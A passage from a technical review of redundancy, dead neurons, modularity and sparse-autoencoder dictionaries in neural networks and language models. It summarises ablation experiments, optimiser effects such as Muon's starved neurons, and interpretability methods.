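The researchers then took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and set those neurons to the values they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

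| Domain of the neurons | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

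This is a double dissociation for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. The difference for social reasoning was in the same direction but was not statistically significant in the ablation test. In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Zeroing a larger set of language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing physical-reasoning neurons made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact.

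### How separate the domains are

The drop of 25.9 points is larger than removing the neurons alone would cause, because the replacement values carry information about a different problem and push the model towards a wrong answer. The damage therefore includes spoofing as well as deletion. When Han and colleagues used mean or zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points within the domains and by 0.6 or 0.7 points outside them. The domains still differed, but the model could do without its most important neurons on most questions. The other neurons must therefore carry much of the same information or be able to compensate.

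The separation also depends on how many neurons one counts. With the top 5% for each task instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%. Giving the top 5% their alternative values in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The model seems to have a small number of fairly specialised neurons and a much larger number that several domains share.

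Even the top 0.1% of neurons are less separate than the figures may suggest. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 23% of their entries, so most of a task's top neurons are not on the list of another task from the same domain. An overlap of 3.0% is small, but about 60 times what two random lists would have. Part of that excess probably arises because the top neurons of different domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

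A more basic limit of the scoring method is that it can find only neurons whose activation differs between the two prompts in a pair. Suppose a neuron helps the model process any sum and has the same activation on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Its score is zero, and swapping in its alternative value changes nothing, even if the model depends on it. Any machinery that all four domains share could consist of such neurons. The experiment is therefore good at finding neurons that carry the details of a particular problem, but it cannot show that the domains have little else in common.

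Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so neurons that respond to these words could produce the same groups without any reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that ranged from shared words to sentence meaning. They compared each grouping with the four domains on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, but this effect was much smaller when similarity was measured by sentence meaning rather than by shared words.

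These controls compare the prompts, so they may miss similarities in the answers. Most arithmetic tasks have numeric answers, and neurons that promote numbers would be useful in all of those. Seven of the nine physical tasks also use the same template, with two worked examples before the question.

As a further control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. They take this as evidence that the domains appear only in models that can solve the tasks. GPT-2 small must represent words for objects and feelings in some way, so vocabulary alone does not seem to be enough to separate the kinds of reasoning.

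The control has two weaknesses, though. First, GPT-2 small usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair, and its accuracy on the reasoning tasks was between 3% and 9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A score based on the difference between two prompts measures little when the model hardly responds to that difference. Second, GPT-2 small is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. A large model partway through training, when it has learned the words but cannot yet do the reasoning, would be a closer comparison.

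The language neurons are the clearest example of components that can appear useless. Replacing their values lowered performance on the other tasks by only half a point, so someone who tested only arithmetic could conclude that they are unnecessary. They may still be active during arithmetic, because Han and colleagues measured the effect of replacing their values, not whether they were active. The 46 lists each contain 0.1% of a network's neurons, so together they cover at most 4.6%, and the study does not establish what the rest do.

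### Neuron communities

Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that a model uses together and only afterwards asked what they do. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts:

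1. For each prompt, they estimated how much every MLP neuron influenced the most likely next token, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of that token's log probability.
2. They kept the top five neurons in each layer.
3. They linked two neurons if both were in the top five on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict.
4. An algorithm divided the resulting network of links into groups, which they call communities. They repeated this at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

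They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community had to pass three tests on a prompt, in one or more of the layers it spans: zeroing its neurons had to change the prediction substantially, zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers had to leave it nearly unchanged, and zeroing both groups had to change it substantially. Without the third test, the second would mean little. In the last two tests, they spared a few neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

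They measured each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. If the model is certain of a token and the ablation halves that token's probability, the divergence is about 0.69. They counted a divergence of at least 0.7 as a substantial change and treated a prediction as nearly unchanged if the divergence was at most 0.2.

One community has six neurons, in six layers, that make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing them changes the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six and four of the widely used neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, produced a median of 0.053.

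Zeroing everything in those layers except the four widely used neurons gave a median of 3.15, lower than the 4.99 from zeroing only the six. Without the six, the other neurons in these layers apparently move the prediction further from the right answer.

A test that averages loss over general text would probably miss this community. If one token in 300 is "an", and removing the six neurons raises the loss on the next token by 5, the average loss rises by less than 0.02. The neurons would look prunable, although the model's grammar after "an" depends on them.

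The six neurons are also partly redundant. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of keeping and removing them on 100 prompts. Of the other neurons in the six layers, they kept only the widely used ones and zeroed the rest. With all six neurons present, the mean divergence was 0.06, and removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the strongest neuron and one other raised it to 0.65, removing a third raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. With only the strongest of the six present, the divergence was 0.68.

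As with squared error, two equal small disturbances should together raise the divergence about four times as much as one. Removing both neurons raised it by 0.59, while removing either one raised it by no more than about 0.01, so the joint effect is far larger than additive contributions would produce while the changes are small. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which each neuron supports the same outcome and a few votes are enough. But they did not record how the remaining neurons respond when one is removed, so the neurons could be either duplicates or backups. Not all communities have this kind of redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

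The "an" community is selective as well as necessary. Of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". The researchers tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was in the top five for its layer, so they could have missed small effects on other prompts.

### What the communities leave unexplained

On 10.3% of the new prompts, some community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure was 8.7% when one community had to account for at least four layers, and 3.3% when it had to account for twelve. The communities that passed are partial explanations, because the rest of the network runs normally during the tests.

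Chance accounts for part of the coverage. In a smaller experiment, the researchers randomly swapped neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. A shuffled community might cover a prompt if it happens to receive one neuron that is decisive by itself.

Most of the communities handle something much narrower than the domains in Han and colleagues' study. A language model labeled 42.3% of them as completing common phrases such as "each other", 19.5% as lowering the probability of a particular word, and only 3.7% as retrieving facts or computing something. If these are modules, there are thousands of them, and many contain fewer than ten neurons.

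The prompts without a community are hard to interpret. The model may handle them with many neurons that each contribute a little, as superposition would predict, but the method could also have missed small groups. It examines only the last token of each prompt, so it cannot find neurons that read the two numbers of a sum at earlier positions. It also assigns each neuron to at most one community at each level of detail, which would break up groups that share neurons. Finally, the data may have included too few examples of rare behaviours to link the right neurons. Small groups could therefore explain more than 10.3% of the model's work, and the remaining 89.7% is not evidence that the rest is spread thinly.

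### Task-specific attention heads

Attention heads are also candidates for modules. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that a model needs for mathematics, programming, swearing or rhyming. Their method needed 100 to 200 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and about 5,000 for choosing five heads one after another.

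They zeroed a different random set of heads in each evaluation and recorded the model's accuracy. They then fitted the equation

y = Φx + ε

where y is the list of accuracies relative to the intact model, Φ records which heads were missing in each run, x is the unknown effect of each head, and ε is the error. With 1,024 unknowns and 100 measurements, many solutions fit equally well. The fitting procedure prefers solutions in which most effects are zero, so it works if only a few heads matter.

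Removing the top five heads for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on school-level word problems by 40.6 points, but its average accuracy on four general tests by only 1.0 point. In Qwen2.5-7B, the losses were 60.5 points on the word problems and 1.0 point on the general tests. For programming, accuracy on the task fell by 7 to 49 points across six models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero about 175 heads per question in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss on MMLU, so the number of heads removed evidently does not reliably predict the damage.

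The word problems require a written solution, which is easier to disrupt than a multiple-choice answer on the general tests, so the difference in format could explain part of the contrast. But removing the same heads also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a simple arithmetic test that the researchers scored the same way as the general tests. Two of the heads account for most of the loss on word problems, about 35 points. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same two heads attending to the first and second numbers in a sum.

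These heads are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, the model performed poorly when the researchers kept the task's heads and removed most of the others. Some of the other heads serve many tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single head from the second layer lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and left them out of the task-specific lists, so those lists are specific partly because of how the heads were selected. One universal head, in the first layer, gives nearly all of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. This attention sink would look idle in a recording, yet removing it lowered the programming score by 47 points.

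The method assumes that the effects of missing heads add up, which makes duplicates hard to find. Suppose two heads are perfect substitutes, each missing from one run in ten. When the first is missing, the second is also missing a tenth of the time, so the fitted effect of each head is a tenth of the drop in performance when both are missing. Testing heads one at a time would be worse, since it would give each an effect of zero.

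A head is also easy to mislabel. In the two smallest Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy to chance on MMLU and on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Bair and colleagues think the head handles the multiple-choice format that both tests use, rather than factual knowledge. Performance on the other general tests hardly changed, which fits this interpretation. Asking for the same facts in another format would test it.

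### Experts as built-in modules

Mixture-of-experts models contain structural modules by design, since each expert has its own weights. For each token, a small part of the layer called the router scores the experts and selects which ones run. But having separate weights does not make an expert a functional module. If the router sorted tokens by spelling, for example, every expert would take part in every task.

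Experts can specialise without harming the model. Bair and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which specialisation improved performance and efficiency. Han and colleagues describe a 2026 model by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who gave its experts a division of labour modelled on the brain. The model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer. Since its designers induced the specialisation, this is not evidence that ordinary routing produces the same division.

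An expert also isn't dispensable just because it is rarely used, since an average can hide the damage from removing it, as with the "an" community. The damage may be negligible in practice if the tokens it processes are scattered through all kinds of text, but if they all come from one rare language, the model may no longer be able to write that language.

When an expert is removed, the router can also send that expert's tokens to the next-best expert. A small drop in performance may therefore mean that the missing expert contributed little or that its replacement does nearly the same job. Zeroing the expert's output without rerouting its tokens could separate these cases. If the drop is then large, the experts overlap in function, but if it is still small, the expert adds little on those tokens.

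## Changing how networks are trained

Training the same network twice with one setting changed can show why training produces spare components. If they appear in one version but not the other, and this holds over several random starts, the setting caused them. Comparing two finished networks seldom helps, because they usually differ in many ways at once, as GPT-2 small and Chinchilla 7B do. Removing components from a finished network can show what they do, but not why training produced them.

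Changing one training setting often changes others, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. A wider network, for example, also has more parameters and may need a different learning rate. Finding the cause of spare components also doesn't establish their function. A network could acquire duplicates because it is wide and still make good use of them.

### Wider networks

If a network has spare units because it is larger than its task requires, widening it should add mostly spare units. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard width. They measured prunability by how many units they could remove at random before 20% of the predicted labels changed. They measured redundancy by how many more units a layer had than the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in its activity.

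With two exceptions, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable and redundant units. Suppose a layer of 100 units has 40 prunable ones, and this number grows by a factor of 2.3 with each doubling. At 400 units, about 212 are prunable and 188 are not, up from 60. The real networks also gained both prunable units and others, so they used some of the extra width. In untrained networks with random weights, the expected number of such prunable or redundant units grows only in proportion to width, so training must contribute to the faster growth.

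Casper and colleagues varied dropout, weight decay and data augmentation in one architecture and found only modest effects on these trends. This is evidence against dropout being the main source of spare units there. Changing the variance of the starting weights had a larger effect, shifting the balance between prunable and redundant units. Networks that memorised random labels also gained spare units as they widened, so spare units do not guarantee good performance on new data.

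These results fit the leftover explanation, but they also fit the explanation that units share the work. Removing half of a wide layer leaves more units than removing half of a narrow one. If every unit carries the same signal with some noise, the wide layer will seem easier to prune even though none of its units is useless.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found a way to distinguish between these possibilities. They kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, set the others to zero and left all the weights unchanged. They then measured how far the test error exceeded that of a large ensemble of networks. Above a certain group size, this excess fell as 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept. This is the rate expected from averaging independent errors, whereas adding neurons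 that did nothing would not have reduced the excess.

A group needed about 50 neurons for telling odd digits from even ones, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph. The full layers had 512 to 1,024 neurons, enough for five to ten such groups. Each group could reconstruct the activity of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones. The duplication is between groups, so a neuron in one clone need not have a counterpart in another.

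Clones appeared only in wide networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training data. In one CIFAR-10 network, the training error reached zero after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, the training error of random groups of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero, and the test error fell slightly.

Weight decay may encourage clones because the penalty is smaller when a signal is spread over several outgoing weights. One weight of 1 has a squared penalty of 1, while four weights of 0.25 have a total penalty of 0.25. This calculation leaves out the penalty on the incoming weights, so it is only part of a possible explanation.

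The experiment is good evidence for duplication in the last layer of image classifiers. The result may not apply to language models, which usually train on too much text to predict all of it without error.

### Do spare units help the search?

A spare unit could help training find a good solution even if the finished network does not need it. Frankle and Carbin tested this in their lottery ticket experiments. They trained an image classifier, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained it again. In small classifiers, the remaining network could match the original with less than a fifth of the weights. It did worse when they gave the same connections new random starting values.

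The trained network therefore did not need the deleted weights, but success depended on suitable starting values. A larger network is more likely to contain a suitable combination of starting values, and its spare weights may be the ones that were not part of such a combination. This supports the explanation that spare weights are left over from training, while giving them a use during training. However, the experiments deleted individual weights, so they do not show that whole neurons or attention heads are left over in the same way.

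Another test is to vary when a network is pruned. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that remove whole neurons from ResNet-50. The unpruned network classified 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With about 80% of its weights removed, it reached 28.3% when a method called SNAP pruned it at the start of training, and 68.7% when a modified version of SNAP pruned it early in training.

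The extra neurons may therefore be most useful at the beginning of training. But part of the 40-point gap could arise because an untrained network gives SNAP little information about which neurons to keep. An experiment that kept the same final set of neurons in both runs, and changed only when the others were removed, would separate the two causes. Wild and Anderson's language model showed a similar pattern. It could lose its silent neurons partway through training but performed worse when it was narrow from the start.

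### Noise can kill neurons

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also found that in ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, the number of dead channels rose suddenly early in training, and few recovered. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger penalties on the weights all caused more neurons to die.

They suspected that noise was partly responsible for dead neurons. Training estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, so the updates fluctuate. A dead ReLU neuron has zero gradient, so its own weights stop fluctuating, and noise can kill a neuron more easily than revive it. If 1% of live neurons die on each pass through the data and 4% of dead ones revive, the dead share settles at 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If only 1% revive, it settles at 50%.

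To test this, the researchers trained small networks on 10,000 images of digits using different kinds of noise. Ordinary gradient noise produced many dead neurons. Random noise that also moved the weights of silent neurons produced far fewer. In ResNet-18, adding artificial noise only to live neurons caused more neurons to die. These results are strong evidence that some neurons die because of how training moves the weights, not simply because they aren't needed for the task.

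Useful neurons may be less likely to die, since their gradients can pull them back towards activity. Removing dead neurons from ResNet-18 every 1,000 steps did not significantly change its performance, so the network did not need them later as backups. Encouraging more neurons to die eventually reduced accuracy. ResNet-50 fell from 75.0% to 71.5% accuracy when a method based on noise and penalties removed 62% of its neurons.

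### Penalties and dead neurons in language models

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty on the absolute size of MLP activations in models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and ReLU in the MLP gates. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the average number of neurons a token activated in a layer from 911 to 29, out of 5,632. With the penalty, over 30% of the neurons gave no output across a training step of about a million tokens.

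The penalty barely changed average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, which fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. But it raised the loss from 2.255 to 2.297, which corresponds to about 4% higher perplexity.

The researchers then tested whether dead neurons caused this drop in performance. After every training step, they moved the gate weights of any dead neuron a tenth of the way towards new random values. This nearly eliminated dead neurons, but the loss stayed at 2.298. Accuracy rose to 46.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

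At this scale, making almost a third of the neurons available again did not help the model predict text. This supports the leftover explanation, but the revived neurons may have learned very little, since a neuron that fires once in a million tokens counts as alive. The penalty also discouraged the model from using them. A model trained on more than this one's 30 billion tokens might make more use of them.

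ReLU's zero gradient seems to make training harder. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) let some gradient through by choosing at random between ReLU and SiLU whenever a neuron's input was negative. They switched to plain ReLU for the last 5% of training. In a three-billion-parameter model, this gave a loss of 1.992, compared with 2.043 for ReLU throughout and 1.974 for SiLU. The method closed about three-quarters of the gap between ReLU and SiLU in that model, and about 60% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

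The final model used ReLU, so much of ReLU's disadvantage must come from training rather than from what a ReLU network can compute. But the gain need not come from reviving dead neurons, because live neurons also received gradients on inputs where ReLU would have blocked them.

### How Muon starves neurons

Most recent language models do not use plain ReLU, so exact zero gradients cannot explain their nearly inactive neurons. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause in Muon, an increasingly popular optimiser for language models.

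Muon keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix. Call this average M. In the matrices that feed an MLP, each of the m rows holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and each of the n columns corresponds to one input dimension. Muon splits M into three factors and drops the middle one:

M = UΣVᵀ

update = −ηUVᵀ

Here Σ contains the strengths of the directions in M, and η is the learning rate. Dropping Σ gives every direction equal strength, but some neurons may still receive larger updates than others.

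Suppose two neurons read the same two inputs and have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 0.03). Muon changes these to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both neurons receive updates of the same size. If the neurons instead read a single input and have gradients 3 and 0.03, Muon can only rescale both gradients by the same factor. This gives about 1 and 0.01, so the second neuron's update is still 100 times smaller than the first's.

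MLPs usually have more neurons than input dimensions, so they are open to this problem. Dewulf and colleagues measure a neuron's share of the update by its leverage, ℓᵢ, the squared length of row i of U. The average leverage is n/m. If row i of M has length at most ε, then

ℓᵢ ≤ ε²/σ²

where σ is the smallest strength in Σ. A neuron with a very small gradient therefore receives a very small update unless σ is also small. It then contributes little to the output, so its outgoing weights may receive small gradients too, which keeps its own gradient small. In the researchers' models, leverage split into one cluster near the average and another near zero.

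They looked for such neurons in two released models trained with Muon. They called a neuron dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both input matrices and its activity was below 5% of the layer's median. Neurons that meet this definition are nearly inactive but may still activate slightly.

Rnj-1, with 8.3 billion parameters, had about 5,630 such neurons, or 1.1% of its MLP neurons, mostly in the first ten layers. The researchers tested two sets of web text, one of code and one of mathematics, and 99.7% of the neurons they flagged on any set were inactive on all four. This makes idle modules an unlikely explanation, at least for these kinds of text.

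Laguna-XS.2 has 33.4 billion parameters and uses experts in every layer except the first. About 28.6% of the neurons in the first layer met the criteria. The experts had no such problem, which the theory predicts because each expert has fewer neurons than input dimensions. But the first layer also differs in position, which could matter because OPT's dead neurons were concentrated in early layers too. The study of released models also had no matching models trained with another optimiser, so it cannot establish that Muon caused their inactive neurons.

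The training experiments are better evidence of cause. Dewulf and colleagues modified Muon to give every row of these matrices an update of equal length. This method, U-NorMuon, eliminated the nearly inactive neurons in every setting they tested. The table compares its effects with those of reviving ReLU neurons. The models were trained on different text, so only the changes within a row of the table are comparable.

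| Change to training | Parameters | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive dead neurons (Cetin and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 2.297 → 2.298 | 46.2% → 46.6% |
| Equalise Muon's updates (Dewulf and colleagues) | 340 million | 2.591 → 2.561 | 45.6% → 45.8% |
| Equalise Muon's updates (Dewulf and colleagues) | 1.1 billion | – | 56.0% → 55.5% |

Preventing neurons from becoming inactive does not guarantee a better model. Equalising updates across neurons reduced the loss at 340 million parameters, but it also changed the updates of neurons that were already active, so preventing inactivity may not fully explain the improvement.

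A second method, Aurora, equalises the rows while staying closer to Muon's original update. It raised average accuracy at 1.1 billion parameters from 56.0% to 57.2%. Nearly all of this gain came from MMLU, where accuracy rose from 29.7% to 38.8%. Without MMLU, the average rose only from 59.7% to 59.8%. Aurora's advantage in training loss grew as the researchers widened the MLPs, which fits the idea that Muon wastes more of a wide layer. The evidence supports the view that some leftover components are neurons the optimiser fails to train, but how much they harm performance is still uncertain.

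### A gate in place of an attention sink

Attention sinks may exist because attention weights must sum to 1. Changing a head so that it can output nothing is a direct test of this explanation. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the output of attention by a gate that depends on the current token. A gate value near zero, such as 0.01, suppresses the output regardless of where the attention weights fall.

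Attention sinks disappeared when the gates were sparse, meaning mostly close to zero. This happened in both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, including an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters. The result is good evidence that sinks let attention heads output very little on tokens where their output would be of little use.

The heads may be just as inactive without sinks, since the gate now suppresses their outputs instead. Counting the heads with small outputs in matched models with and without gating would show whether gating makes heads more active. Gating also improved the models' performance, but this is weak evidence that the sinks themselves were harmful, because gating adds a non-linear step that makes attention more expressive.

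### The curse of depth

Most current transformers rescale the residual stream before passing it to each attention or MLP block, but add the block's output to the unscaled stream. The stream therefore tends to grow, as in the earlier example of layers that each add an unrelated vector of length 1. After 100 such layers its length is 10, so another layer changes it by only about 10%. In 2025, Sun and colleagues argued that deep layers therefore pass the stream through almost unchanged, a weakness they called the curse of depth.

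*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of depth by training models with 12 to 32 layers while keeping other settings fixed. In the deeper models, individual layers had less effect on later ones and were easier to swap with one another. This supports the view that extra depth produces less useful layers. The experiment does not isolate normalisation as the cause, because deeper models also have more parameters to train.

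Sun and colleagues' proposed fix, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the rescaled input to layer l by 1/√l:

input to layer l = LayerNorm(h)/√l

At layer 16, for example, the factor is 1/4. The factor is meant to slow the growth of the stream so that later layers matter more, but it also shrinks those layers' outputs. In the simple example above, if outputs shrink in proportion to inputs, the stream's length after 100 layers is about 2.3 instead of 10. Layer 100's output is 0.1 instead of 1, so its relative contribution drops from about 10% to 4%. Any benefit must therefore depend on how the weights adapt during training, or on a stream that would otherwise grow faster than in this example.

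*IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, adopts LayerNorm Scaling and suggests that it may help more at greater depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) suggests that any gain does not extend to very deep models. In its tests, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while those with the standard arrangement kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. The result held when each method used its own best learning rate. *LayerRoPE* proposes a rival method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

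Moving the rescaling step may work better. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) placed it after each addition and also changed the path that carries the stream past each layer. Their models outperformed the standard arrangement at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers. This supports the idea that normalisation is part of the cause, but they made both changes at once, so the improvement may not come from normalisation alone. Better predictions also do not show that individual layers became harder to remove.

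*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models that gained layers during training generally used their later layers more than models that had all their layers from the start. It tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The same was true when both kinds of model used LayerNorm Scaling, so that method does not fully correct the underuse of later layers.

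The evidence from released models is less clear. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* that the share of layers doing effective work stayed about the same across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. That share should fall in the deeper models if extra depth alone makes layers less useful, but the models also differ in width, which could hide the effect.

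Liu and colleagues favour averaging, the main alternative to the pass-through explanation of deep layers. Both explanations predict that one deep layer is easy to remove, but they differ when many are removed at once. Pass-through layers can all be removed with little loss, whereas removing more of the layers that contribute to an average does increasing damage. Repeating the removal test in models that differ only in normalisation would show whether normalisation changes how much the deep layers do.

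### Training for modularity

Researchers can also try to create modules by penalising connections. One option is to penalise the number of connections. Another is to give each neuron a position and penalise longer connections more. Either could separate functions, but a length penalty can also encourage duplication. Suppose two distant modules use the same signal. A single connection of length 10 would add more to the penalty than a second copy of the unit with three connections of length 1. With the second copy, the network would look more modular but contain a redundant unit.

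Separate connections also do not guarantee separate functions, as Béna and Goodman found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021). *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

In that paper, groups of neurons instead compete for each input, so that only a few groups respond. Accuracy stayed close to normal, and the groups' activity correlated with particular classes of input. Competition during training can therefore produce the selective activity that the idle-module explanation requires, but the result does not show that ordinary networks develop such competition. Correlated activity is also weaker evidence for a module than a double dissociation, because other groups might be able to do the same work.

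### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that standard training often produces the opposite of modularity. They call a representation fractured if it splits what should be one function into separate, partly redundant pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. A fractured network might draw the left and right halves of a symmetrical face separately, and an entangled one might change the eyes whenever a weight that controls the mouth changes.

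Kumar and colleagues mainly compare small networks that each draw a single image. People had evolved some of these networks by repeatedly choosing images they found interesting. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same images. Both kinds of network gave the same output, but changing individual weights in the evolved networks often altered a recognisable part of the image, while changing them in the trained networks tended to distort it in less orderly ways.

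*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a difference that intervention can reveal but observing the outputs cannot. The result also shows how duplication and entanglement could occur together even when a network has enough capacity. The network may compute the same thing in several places because training never combined the copies, and each copy may have become mixed with something else.

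The evidence that gradient descent is responsible is weaker. The evolved networks reached their images through many intermediate ones that people selected, while the networks trained with gradient descent were trained directly on the final image. This difference could matter more than the method of changing the weights. A network that draws one image also gains little from separating parts that never vary independently, whereas a language model must handle many combinations of words and ideas. Training with gradient descent on the same sequence of intermediate images would test whether the sequence matters, and training on many related images would test whether variety leads the network to combine its duplicate pieces.

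## Decomposing activations and weights

If features are in superposition, neurons and heads may be the wrong units to study. Researchers have looked for better units by splitting a network's activations into features and its weights into mechanisms.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector x from one place in a network, converts it into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild x from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

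fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

Each entry i in the dictionary has a direction dᵢ, and fᵢ(x) is how active that entry is on the input x. The autoencoder learns the directions, the weights eᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second term penalises activity, which keeps most entries at zero. This term includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

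The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate strong features and miss weak ones. Suppose x is exactly 3 times an entry of length 1, and λ = 1. The loss is then (3 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 2.5 instead of 3. If the true value were below 0.5, f would stay at zero.

If a dictionary has far more entries than the layer has dimensions, and each entry matches a recognisable property and affects the model's behaviour as expected, the layer seems to represent more features than it has dimensions. Researchers therefore offer such dictionaries as evidence of superposition.

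### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team's previous study had used a one-layer transformer. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet and called an entry dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Live entries |
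|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but residual streams usually have thousands of dimensions, so even the smallest dictionary had many more live entries than dimensions.

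One entry responded to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. To test such interpretations, the researchers had another Claude model rate how well the activating text matched each description. They also changed the activity of entries and report that the model's output changed in ways that fitted the interpretations, including for entries related to deception, sycophancy and bias.

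The causal tests are better evidence than the descriptions because they show that the model responds to these directions. But a model may respond to a direction it does not normally use as a separate unit. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features capture the model's own computation.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely but now know much more about the method's faults. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list dead entries, duplicated features and dictionaries that change with the random starting weights. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for detecting and changing some behaviours, but point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

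### What the size of a dictionary proves

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so that size is not a count of the network's features. Dictionaries for the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had between 1.0 and 11.7 million live entries. The larger ones may capture some features that the smaller ones miss, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. But a larger dictionary can also split one feature into several.

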